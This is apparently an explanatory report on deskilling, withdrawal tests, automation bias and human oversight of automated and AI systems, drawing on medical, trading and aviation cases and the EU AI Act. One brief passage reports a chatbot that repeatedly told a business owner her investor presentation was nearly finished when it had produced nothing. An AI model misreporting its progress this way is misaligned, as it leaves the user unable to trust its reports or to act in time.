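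The link between editing and confidence has at least three possible explanations. Editing might make people more confident, confident people might edit more, or people who know the subject might both edit more and feel more confident. Baldeo favours the first when she says in the release that users felt more confident "because of tool usage", but a correlation cannot show which explanation is right. An experiment could test hers by randomly telling some people to revise the AI's suggestions and others to accept them. Even then, confidence would not show that the revisions were improvements. In the invented X-ray example, doctors who overruled the program introduced more errors than they corrected.

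The press release also claims that the findings do not support the view that AI causes cognitive decline. That is true, but a survey of how people felt about ten tasks could hardly have detected such a decline.

### What people with brain implants report

People with implanted devices have a more immediate reason to wonder which of their actions and feelings are their own. Hit rates like those of the brain-computer copilot can't show which ones are, so researchers have interviewed users.

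In *Embodiment and Estrangement* (2019), Frederic Gilbert and colleagues interviewed six people with epilepsy who had tried an implant that warned them when a seizure was likely. The implant did not prevent seizures or move anything, but some described a stronger sense of self and of control. Their actual control may also have increased, because someone who expects a seizure can take medication or avoid a busy road. Others described great distress and a loss of control. One woman had come to regard the device as part of herself and grieved when she had to give it up after its maker ran out of money.

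Deep brain stimulation, in which electrodes send pulses into the brain, raises a different problem because the device can change the user's mood. In 2016 Eran Klein and colleagues published interviews with people who had received it for depression or obsessive-compulsive disorder. Some wondered how much of what they felt was their own, and some wanted more say over how the device worked. A patient who can turn the stimulation down has more control over it, but she may still not know whether her wish to do so comes from the illness, the device or neither. The interviews covered small groups of volunteers in medical trials and treatment, so they show that such experiences occur but not how common they are.

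### When control and the feeling of it differ

A trader with a working slider, a stop button she has tried, and a screen that shows every purchase has a lot of control and probably feels that she does. During the Bloomberg outage, traders with blank screens had little control and knew it. Knowing this was unpleasant, but it protected them somewhat, because people who know they cannot see prices can stop trading or pick up the telephone.

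A person can also have a lot of control and hardly feel it. If the trader's algorithm keeps to the deadline and maximum price she sets, whatever the market does, she is like the person who sets the target for Ashby's perfect machine. Berberian's results suggest that she may still feel like a spectator. A fund manager who judged her control by how much of it she felt might give her more buttons to press, and she might then buy at worse prices.

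The slot-machine players who stopped the reels themselves had the opposite problem. They felt some control over a result that the machine had already determined. A business owner in Beacock and colleagues' study had a similar experience when she asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. She checked on it several times, and each time it said the work was nearly finished. Ten hours before the meeting, she found that she had no presentation and had to make it herself. If the chatbot had crashed when she first asked, she could have started much earlier.

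## Testing what people can do once the tool is taken away

The business owner whose chatbot let her down could make the presentation herself, but she might not have managed it if she had left every presentation to a chatbot for the previous five years. A withdrawal test checks for this loss of ability by measuring how well people perform after a tool they have been using is taken away.

### How to run the test

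Suppose the fund wants to know what its execution algorithm does to its traders' own skill. It could ask them all to work an order by hand in a simulator and score the results out of 100. It would then give half of them, chosen at random, the algorithm for six months, take it away and repeat the test. In invented numbers:

| Group | Before, by hand | During the six months | Afterwards, by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
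| Experienced traders with the algorithm | 80 | 90 | 74 |
| Experienced traders without it | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| New recruits with the algorithm | 40 | 88 | 50 |
| New recruits without it | 40 | 55 | 65 |

The experienced traders who used the algorithm scored 6 points lower than before, while those who did not use it stayed at 80. This loss of skill through lack of practice is called deskilling. The recruits who used the algorithm improved by 10 points, but those who worked by hand improved by 25, so the first group gained 15 points less skill than they would have without the algorithm. The fund would miss this shortfall if it compared the recruits only with their earlier selves. Their scores with the algorithm would badly mislead the fund, because they are almost as high as the experts'.

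The fund should also repeat the final test after a week or two. People who have just lost a tool may do badly because they are surprised, annoyed or out of the habit of concentrating. If they soon recover, they still had the skill, but the temporary drop still matters to a trader whose algorithm fails suddenly. Few studies have done all of this.

### Doctors who already had the skill

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube and removes any adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

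Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with unaided ones from the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so they had already acquired the skill.

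The study is a before-and-after comparison with no control group of doctors who never had the AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall in detection. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, the computer scientist Venet Osmani notes that the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, and that tired or hurried doctors find less. But Budzyń and colleagues explain that the extra patients came mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take people from the waiting list. The study did not count screening examinations, so the doctors' total workload may have risen by much less than those figures suggest. The suspension could still have changed the kind of patients they saw. The researchers adjusted for age and sex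 and found a similar fall, but they did not know why 37 per cent of the patients had come for a colonoscopy.

The fall was also uneven. The five women doctors' rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, which accounts for about two-thirds of the overall drop. The 14 men's rate fell from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent, which could be chance. Rates fell furthest at the centres where they had been highest, as one would expect if some of those high rates had been due to chance. Advanced adenomas matter most, and the number found per colonoscopy did not change.

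Osmani also doubts that people with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. The researchers offer a similar explanation. They think that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it, and they cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was marking growths. If so, the study may have detected a lapse in attention more than a loss of skill. Missed adenomas would be just as bad for patients either way, but the remedy would be different.

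Budzyń's team described their study as hypothesis-generating and called for trials when they replied to letters about it, including one by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) with the same title as the study. A later review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, searched for direct evidence that AI had deskilled clinicians and found only this study.

A Norwegian trial has since come closer to a full withdrawal test. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth of any kind) of 5 millimetres or more:

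| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more while they had the AI. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was detectably better or worse after the AI was taken away than before it was introduced. This is evidence against lasting deskilling, but not strong evidence. The results for the experienced doctors are compatible with a fall of about 5 points. These doctors also did no better with the AI, so they may never have relied on it. Three of the seven less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. As in Poland, there was no comparison group, so nobody knows how much the less experienced doctors would have improved without the AI in the roughly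 year and a half between the first and last phases.

Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Both results could therefore be right. Doctors might do worse on days without AI while they still use it on other days, and recover after they stop using it altogether. That would be bad news for hospitals that buy AI, because they will mostly face the first situation, when the software fails or a doctor works a shift in a room without it.

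### Accountants and pilots

Some losses take longer than three months to appear. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, studied a company whose accountants had relied for years on software that automated much of their work. When the company replaced it with a less automated program, the accountants could not carry out one of their own accounting processes. An earlier paper by four of the same researchers, *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018), apparently describes the same case, in which managers discontinued a program for tracking fixed assets such as buildings and equipment. One accountant said that with automation "you don't really start to contemplate the deep origin of things".

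Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe a loop in which people rely on software because it works, and assume that all is well. They then pay less attention to what it is doing, to maintaining their own knowledge and to checking the results. Their understanding declines, which makes them rely on the software more. Workers and managers may not notice, because the accounts are still correct. According to Rinta-Kahila (2024), the accounting manager still thought the software highly beneficial and blamed complacency for his team being caught off guard.

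The case shows that a whole department can lose the ability to do a job, at least for a time. It covers only one company, chosen because it had gone wrong, so it can't be used to estimate how often this happens. It also doesn't separate losing a skill from never acquiring one. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues call both "skill erosion", and without an earlier test nobody can tell how much any particular accountant once knew.

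In a 2016 study by Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann, 126 airline pilots flew a runway approach by hand in a simulator, without the guidance they normally follow. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings a month, kept to the flight path less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. The airline had not assigned pilots to long-haul or short-haul at random, and nobody had tested them earlier in their careers, but the results are what one would expect if pilots lose the skill without practice.

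Two years earlier, Stephen Casner and colleagues had tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and found that their handling of the controls was mostly intact, even when they said they seldom practised it. They had more trouble with the thinking manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots who said their minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at this. The two studies' findings on control handling differ somewhat, perhaps because they used different tasks and standards. Casner's result suggests that pilots who follow the flight mentally may keep some skills without touching the controls. If that also holds for traders, a trader who watches her algorithm and guesses its next purchase may keep more skill than one who reads her e-mail.

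### Learners who never acquire the skill

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), researchers at the AI company Anthropic tested how using AI affects people learning a new skill, who have no existing skill to lose. They asked 52 software engineers, mostly junior, to complete two programming tasks with Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) that none of the engineers knew. Half of the engineers, chosen at random, had an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on the concepts they had just used, on reading code and on finding faults in it.

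Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows* reports that the engineers with AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and those without it 67 per cent. The gap is 17 percentage points, so the AI group scored about a quarter less, though some accounts call this "17% lower". The AI group was not significantly faster either. One possible reason for the difference in scores, according to The Decoder, is that the engineers without AI ran into more errors, and dealing with these apparently helped them understand how the library worked.

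Engineers who asked the assistant conceptual questions scored 65 per cent or more on the quiz, about the same as the group without AI, while those who had it write the code scored below 40 per cent (InfoQ, 2026). But the engineers chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked good questions may have been better programmers or more interested in learning. The trial was also small, and the quiz came straight after the tasks. Still, the finding goes against the commercial interests of a company that sells AI programming tools, and it is good evidence that people can finish a job with AI and learn less from it.

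*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) tested whether 55 students could recall a line of code from work they had just submitted. Of the 26 who had worked without AI, 22 recalled one accurately, compared with 14 of the 29 who had used ChatGPT. At a later quiz, 12 of the ChatGPT users could not recall any line, compared with one of the students who had worked without AI. Recalling a line doesn't show that someone can program, but people will struggle to correct code they cannot remember submitting.

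The best-known school experiment, published by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues in 2025, had a larger sample and tested two chatbot designs. The researchers assigned classes with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey to practise mathematics in one of three ways. Some used an ordinary chatbot built on GPT-4. Others used a tutor built on the same model, which the researchers had supplied with teachers' advice on each problem and instructed to give hints but not the answer. The rest had only their books and notes. All the students then took an exam with no help.

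Compared with students who had no AI, those with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher in practice and 17 per cent lower in the exam. Students with the guided tutor scored 127 per cent higher in practice and about the same in the exam. The tutor therefore avoided most of the harm but produced no detectable gain in learning. The students with the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less. A teacher who relied on practice scores or on the students' own opinions would have misjudged which group was best prepared.

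### Taking AI away in mid-task

In the school experiment, students practised first and took a separate exam afterwards. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, removed the AI without warning while people were still working. They recruited 354 Americans online to solve 15 fraction problems. A randomly assigned group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. It had been given the solutions in advance, so people could get an answer just by typing "answer?". This group solved 57 per cent of the last three problems, compared with 74 per cent for people who had worked without AI throughout. The AI group also skipped 20 per cent of these problems, compared with 11 per cent for the other group, although wrong answers carried no penalty.

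Liu and colleagues point out a serious flaw in this first experiment. They excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but someone who could not do fractions could pass that test by copying from the AI. This removed 43 of the 163 people who worked alone but only 6 of the 191 with AI, so the AI group kept more of its weakest members.

They therefore ran a second experiment with 667 people, using a short test that everyone took before the AI appeared to decide whom to exclude. The AI group solved 71 per cent of the final problems and the others solved 77 per cent, so the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. The flaw had probably accounted for much of the original gap, though a smaller loss remained. A third experiment found a similar pattern in reading comprehension.

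In the second experiment, 61 per cent of the people with AI said they had mostly used it to get answers. They solved 65 per cent of the final problems, compared with 76 per cent for those who asked for hints or explanations and 89 per cent for those who ignored the AI. The groups had done about equally well at the start. But participants chose how to use the AI, so those who ignored it may have been the most determined people in the study.

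People don't forget how to do fractions in ten minutes, but those with AI had missed some practice that the others got, and they may also have been annoyed at having to work again for a fixed payment of a few dollars. Liu and colleagues think that AI leads people to expect immediate answers and so to give up sooner. Annoyance and this expectation would have the same effect on the last three problems, and only a later test could tell them apart. The immediate effect may still be the important one for someone like a trader, who has to carry on at once, whatever her mood, if her algorithm stops halfway through the morning.

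*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) used a similar three-phase design with logic puzzles, but let people decide whether to ask for help. In the last phase, without AI, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. People consistently performed better with the AI than they did afterwards without it.

### When people keep their gains

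Some people do better after using a tool, even when they no longer have it. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-service workers at a software company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies during live text chats with customers, based on what the most successful workers tended to write. Workers using it resolved about 15 per cent more problems an hour, and the newest and least skilled gained most.

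The researchers used the assistant's occasional outages as an accidental withdrawal test. During outages, workers who had been using the assistant still handled conversations faster than they had before it arrived. The effect grew with the time they had spent using it, which is consistent with learning. But the outages were rare and mostly short, and the researchers measured speed, which is a weaker guide to the quality of the replies. The study also cannot show what would happen after months without the assistant. Still, unlike the participants in most of the experiments, these workers were doing their real jobs.

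Some learning experiments find gains. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, in which access to an AI assistant raised scores on a later supervised test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had it generate text lost their gains once they no longer had access to it.

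These results seem to depend on whether the person still does the mental work that the task requires, with the tool supplying examples or explanations, or whether the tool does that work instead. The customer-service workers read each suggestion, decided whether to use it, and saw how the customer reacted. They did this many times a day, on recurring problems, and the suggestions were examples of the skill they needed. The accountants saw the finished accounts but not the steps that produced them. Students with the ordinary chatbot could copy a solution without working out any part of it.

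*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) puts the same idea in economists' terms, distinguishing AI that complements practice from AI that substitutes for it. It points out that two programmers can produce identical work with AI while only one of them is learning. The study followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Ordinary users whose practice records showed stronger signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly, but this pattern did not appear among users linked to the teams in two major contests. People who reach such contests are unusual in many other ways, so the difference between the groups is only suggestive.

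This explanation is weakened by the fact that most of the evidence for it comes from people who chose their own way of using AI. Bastani's experiment is the important exception, because the researchers decided who got the ordinary chatbot and who got the tutor. The explanation also doesn't fit the Polish doctors very well, because they still had to look at every part of the bowel and AI did only some of the noticing.

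### Skills that people can let go

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues accept that losing an obsolete skill, such as handwriting now that typing has largely replaced it, is harmless, and that maintaining it can waste time better spent learning something else. Van de Sande and colleagues make a similar argument about colonoscopy. A doctor who no longer has to search every frame for growths can concentrate on exposing the whole surface of the bowel and deciding what to do about what the AI finds. They call this skill reallocation and compare it to what happened with calculators and autopilots. In their view, it becomes unsafe only when hospitals fail to preserve the skills that people need when the AI is missing or wrong.

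Calculators are a favourable case for relying on a tool, because they almost never give a wrong answer to a sum typed correctly, and a replacement costs a few pounds and works the same way. The accountants' software was reliable too, but its replacement worked differently, and the accountants were still responsible for the figures. Even with a calculator, people need enough arithmetic to notice that they have typed an extra zero. A trader who enters 2,000,000 shares instead of 200,000 can spot the mistake without long division if she knows roughly how many shares £5 million buys.

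Some skills also help people learn others. An experienced trader may never again need to work an order by hand, but doing so probably taught her how prices respond to large orders, and she uses that knowledge to choose an algorithm and set its limits. A recruit who starts with the algorithm might have to learn this some other way. The fund can safely let a skill go if nobody needs it during a failure, to check the machine, or to learn something else that the fund still wants. Pilots need to be able to fly manually for at least the first of these reasons, because the autopilot can disconnect in flight, as it did on Air France flight 447.

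### How often the tool has to be available

When a skill still matters, a hospital can ask whether the gains with the tool outweigh the losses without it. Take the 6-point loss from Poland, and assume that with the AI on, doctors find adenomas in 5 more patients per hundred than they did before it arrived. If *p* is the share of colonoscopies in which the AI is available, the hospital breaks even when

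5*p* = 6(1 − *p*)

which gives *p* = 6/11, or about 55 per cent. If the AI is available 80 per cent of the time, doctors find adenomas in 2.8 more patients per hundred on average. If it is available 40 per cent of the time, they find them in 1.6 fewer. In general, the break-even share is the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain.

Trials provide some support for the assumed gain of 5 points. *Colorectal Cancer*, a review, cites a meta-analysis of 28 trials in which AI raised detection by a relative 20 per cent, which is 5.7 points on a base of 28.4 per cent. Budzyń and colleagues cite another with an average gain of 8.1 points, which would lower the break-even share to 43 per cent. But *Late‐breaking trials in IBD* describes a trial with 1,373 participants in which the detection rate was 54.7 per cent with AI and 53.9 per cent without. A gain of 0.8 points would raise the break-even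 share to 88 per cent.

As Budzyń and colleagues recognised, trials may overstate how much AI improves on doctors' original performance. They compare doctors with AI to doctors without it during the same period, and the second group may already be doing worse than they used to because they have got used to AI. Part of the measured gain would then only make up for that loss. If 8.1 points is the gain over a rate that has fallen by 6, the improvement over the old rate is 2.1 points, and the break-even share is 6/8.1, or 74 per cent. If the gain over the reduced rate were 5 points, doctors would do worse than before even with the AI always on.

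The Polish figures look like this last case. The detection rate was 28.4 per cent before the AI was introduced. Afterwards, it was 25.3 per cent with the AI and 22.4 per cent without it. The drop from 28.4 to 25.3 was not statistically significant after adjustment, so it does not show that the AI made doctors worse when they used it, but there is no sign of a gain to offset the loss in unaided detection. But if the Norwegian results are right and nothing is lost in the long run, any gain is worth having.

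If a tool rarely fails, lost skill has little effect on average performance. If AI were available in 99 per cent of colonoscopies, a gain of about 0.06 points in detection with AI would offset a 6-point loss without it. This calculation treats every procedure as equally important, which may be roughly true of colonoscopies. But a trading algorithm is more likely to fail on a day of wild price movements, when the trader's own skill matters most. The calculation also counts every adenoma equally. According to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, many of the extra adenomas that AI helps doctors find are tiny, and no randomised trial has yet shown that using AI reduces cancer.

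### What preserves skill

Guided tools have the best evidence, mainly from Bastani's experiment, though the guided tutor there only avoided a loss, which is a modest result. *AI Cosmos* (2026) reports that learners who used its guided workbench gained 0.56 standard deviations more than those with a plain AI assistant. Their lead over learners who used an AI set up to act as a teacher was smaller and could have been due to chance. The study measured these gains immediately, so they may not last. Students may also get around the guidance by opening an ordinary chatbot when the tutor doesn't give them the answer.

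Scheduled practice is the older remedy. Bainbridge recommended a short period of manual control in every shift, and Haslbeck and Hoermann's finding about recent practice supports the idea for pilots. Van de Sande and colleagues propose that doctors regularly work or train with the AI switched off, and that hospitals record performance with and without AI separately. Nobody seems to have tested whether this preserves detection skill. The Polish centres already had the AI off for almost half of the colonoscopies in the second period, and the detection rate fell in those same colonoscopies. If the fall was real, working without the AI on some days was not enough to preserve the skill. One possible reason is that a doctor who misses an adenoma usually never finds out. Practice might work better on recorded examinations, where someone can show the doctor what she missed. The fund could likewise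 use a simulator to show the trader what her order cost and what it would have cost if the algorithm had handled it.

People can also try the task themselves before looking at the machine's answer. There is little direct evidence for this with AI, but research on teaching is encouraging. Tanmay Sinha and Manu Kapur combined 53 studies in 2021 and found that students who attempted problems before being taught how to solve them learned about 0.36 standard deviations more than students who were taught first. Their early attempts often failed, and these failures seem to have helped them in the same way that extra errors helped the engineers without AI. Revising an AI's suggestions may be a weaker form of trying first. People who did so in Baldeo's study felt more confident in their reasoning, but she did not test them without the AI.

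To try first, the trader would write down how she would split the 200,000 shares across the day, without having seen the algorithm's plan. This would take perhaps five minutes. The algorithm could still place the orders, and at the end of the day she could compare her plan with what it did. She would practise choosing the timing and size of orders, but not sending them by hand when the algorithm has stopped.

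## Testing whether people notice and stop errors

A trader who can still work an order by hand will not do so if she does not know anything is wrong. To stop an error, a person needs a signal that something has departed from the plan, time to act, enough understanding to choose what to do, authority to do it, and a means of stopping that works. Suppose the trader's screen shows her algorithm buying much faster than planned. The signal does not help if the order finishes four seconds later, if she mistakes the speed for a normal response to a busy market, if only her manager may cancel, or if the stop button is broken.

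### A basket worth $444 billion

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a public holiday in the UK, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares but created an order to sell $444 billion. Two UK regulators investigated: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which polices conduct in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the soundness of banks and large investment firms. Each regulator's *Final Notice* (2024) describes the morning almost minute by minute.

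The trader was selling a basket, a set of shares that together match an index. The order screen had one field for the basket's value in dollars and another for its quantity in units of the index. The trader typed 58 million into the quantity field. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the basket came to roughly $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

The trader did check the value before going on. The field the trader checked normally shows the quantity multiplied by the index price, but the price feed was down, so the program used −1 as the price. The field showed −58,000,000, which looked like the expected figure apart from the minus sign. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value. Bainbridge had recommended that automatic systems fail obviously, but this one produced a plausible number.

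At 8.56 a window opened with 711 warnings, of which only 18 were visible without scrolling. Sixty-five of the 711 concerned hard blocks, which stop an order and which the user cannot override. The rest were soft blocks, warnings that the user can dismiss. The trader could either cancel everything or override all the soft blocks at once, and overrode them without scrolling down. The most important soft block, a $100 million limit on the basket's total value, was at the bottom of the list. Because of the missing price data, its warning read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found". A final window then gave the total of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

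Citigroup had no hard block on a basket's total value in London, although its New York desk had introduced one in 2013. The London system's only hard blocks applied to each stock separately, at $2 billion or 200 million shares. Under the value limit alone, a basket of 349 stocks could have reached almost $700 billion.

The regulators seem to differ on how much got through. The Prudential Regulation Authority puts the orders in Citigroup's electronic trading system at $196 billion, while a press release from the FCA (2024) says that $189 billion went to the execution algorithm. A breakdown in the FCA's notice shows that these are successive stages:

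| What happened | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader created a basket | 349 | $444bn |
| Hard blocks stopped some orders | 58 | $248bn |
| The rest went to the electronic trading system | 291 | $196bn |
| That system did not accept a few | 7 | $7bn |
| The execution algorithm received the others | 284 | $189bn |
| Automatic controls suspended most of these during trading | 242 | $163bn |
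| The remainder could still trade until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6bn |

Automatic controls thus stopped or suspended about 94 per cent of the basket by value. The algorithm was also set to spread the sales over the whole day, so it had sold only $1.4 billion when the trader cancelled. Even so, an index of European shares fell by just over 4 per cent within five minutes.

Two teams should have noticed the error. The team that usually watched the bank's own orders was on leave, and six minutes before the error it had handed over to a desk that mostly watched clients' orders. The covering desk received 284 alerts, one for each large order, and passed none on. It was busy with clients asking why the market was falling, and was phoning other desks and reading the newswires to find out. The second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed the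 covering desk at 9.31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled, and followed up four hours later when nobody replied.

The trader found the error by accident. At 9.07 they opened a risk screen to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade. They expected a position of plus $1.075 billion but saw minus $800 million, and the negative position was growing quickly. After several attempts they cancelled the order at 9.10, about 15 minutes after entering it. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades, and the two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million.

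The second team lacked most of the signal. The covering desk had it, and the alerts showed that the orders all came from one trader, but the desk did not connect them with the falling market. The trader had clicked past 711 warnings but understood a single number at once because it contradicted a figure they already had in mind.

### Knight Capital: not knowing what to switch off

On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million from 45 minutes of unintended trading. The US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), set out its findings in *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied them.

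Knight was installing new code on eight servers that split customers' orders into smaller ones. A technician missed the eighth server, and nobody checked. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. On seven servers the setting started the new code, but on the eighth it started Power Peg. Power Peg had originally stopped once it had traded enough shares, but in 2005 Knight moved the code that counted them and did not retest the function. The eighth server therefore kept sending orders and turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades.

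Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but the company had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them. At the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. Their monitoring screen did not sound an alarm or display the limit, and its figures were inaccurate because it could not keep up with the volume. The account also collected trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the trades came from.

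Knight had no procedure for such an incident. Its technicians looked for the fault while the system kept trading, and they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Those servers then began to run Power Peg too.

Knight's staff had a signal and presumably the authority to act, but they did not understand the fault well enough to choose the right remedy. A rule to disconnect first and investigate afterwards would have made that understanding unnecessary. Disconnecting also interrupts customers' good orders, so staff who do not know how bad a fault is may hesitate. But the faulty trading cost Knight an average of $10 million a minute. The SEC (2013) concluded that technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, and Knight paid $12 million in penalties to settle the case.

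### Why people trust a wrong answer and ignore a right alarm

In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found two forms of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, in a simulated flight task. When a usually reliable computer aid failed to mention an event, people using it were more likely to miss the event than people working without the aid. People using the aid also followed its advice when reliable instruments contradicted it.

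Doctors can make the same mistakes. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a randomised study by Wang and colleagues in which 40 clinicians looked for a torn knee ligament on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI assistance. This is a share of their errors, not of all scans, so they might still have made fewer errors in total with the AI than without it.

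Clicking past an alarm looks like the opposite fault, since the person trusts the machine too little, but it can come from an equally reasonable habit. Suppose, in an invented example, that 1 order in 1,000 is wrong, and that an alarm catches 99 per cent of the wrong orders but also flags 5 per cent of the good ones. Out of 100,000 orders, 100 are wrong and the alarm catches 99 of them. It also flags 5 per cent of the other 99,900, which is 4,995. The share of alarms that are real is

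99 / (99 + 4,995) ≈ 1.9 per cent

A trader who sends 400 orders a day would see about 20 alarms a day, and one every two or three days would flag a real error. If each alarm takes two minutes to check, she can save 40 minutes a day by dismissing them all. She would be right 98 per cent of the time, but she would let through every error.

Making this alarm more sensitive would hardly help, because even if it caught every wrong order, 98 per cent of alarms would still be false. It would help far more to reduce the false alarms. If the alarm flagged only 0.1 per cent of good orders, half of all alarms would be real. The alarm might have to be less sensitive to achieve this, but even if it caught only 90 of the 100 errors, it could still stop more of them if people checked the orders it flagged.

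In November 2020 a trader on the same Citigroup desk closed a pop-up warning and sent out orders with unintended price limits. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, the trader said the warning often appeared because of problems with market data and price limits. The bank's auditors reported that year that nobody was monitoring whether traders in the region had good reason to override soft blocks. The law firm Linklaters suggests in *The Citi fat finger fines ... and UI design* that the interface may even have trained traders to dismiss warnings. This is plausible, but the regulators did not publish how many of the earlier warnings were false.

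### Laws that require a person to watch

Governments often address the risk of machine error by requiring a person to oversee the system. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 such policy documents. The European Union's data protection law, for example, restricts significant decisions based only on automated processing, and Washington State requires "meaningful human review" when its agencies use facial recognition for high-impact decisions.

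Green argues that such policies let an agency use a risky algorithm on the grounds that a person will catch its mistakes, although most research suggests that people cannot do so reliably. The policies also let the agency and the supplier blame the person nominally in charge of the decision, usually a junior employee. Green would still allow human oversight and some government algorithms, but he would have agencies justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and get public approval before using it.

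His claim about the research is probably too general. In the bird experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues described, people corrected many more of the machine's answers than they spoiled. But that result also supports his demand for evidence case by case. The operator doesn't always take the blame, either. Regulators called the Citigroup trader's typing the immediate cause, yet they fined the bank, mainly for its missing and badly set controls. UK trading rules made the firm responsible for those controls, but a person wrongly refused a benefit by a government algorithm may have no comparable rule to rely on.

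Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the most prominent law of this type. It applies to "high-risk" AI systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education, credit scoring and medicine. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, companies must design these systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and safely halt the system with a stop button or similar control. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

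These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but according to the law firm CMS (2026), an amendment published nine days earlier postponed them. VdA, another law firm, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety rules. The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include trading shares, so financial rules would cover the trader's algorithm instead.

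Article 14 covers most of what a person needs to stop an error, and Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must give its overseers sufficient authority. Neither explicitly requires that overseers have enough time. The provision on automation bias is also hard to apply. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the law's division of responsibility between a system's provider and the organisation using it does not match the causes of the bias. The provider can put a warning in the manual, for instance, but it cannot stop an employer from giving each overseer 300 cases a day. The bias is difficult to prove too, because for many decisions nobody knows the right answer. A recruiter who accepts an AI's ranking of job applicants never learns how the rejected applicants would have done in the job.

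### Planting errors to see who catches them

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking whether oversight is effective. An auditor can work through a checklist, or researchers can watch overseers at work and count how many faulty outputs they detect and correctly override. The checklist is cheaper, but it can confirm that a company has the required safeguards without showing that they work. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) offers a detailed checklist, which includes questions about whether the interface supports effective oversight and whether more than one person checks each case. These are sensible questions, but Citigroup could have answered yes to many like them, because it had warnings, a cancel button and two monitoring teams.

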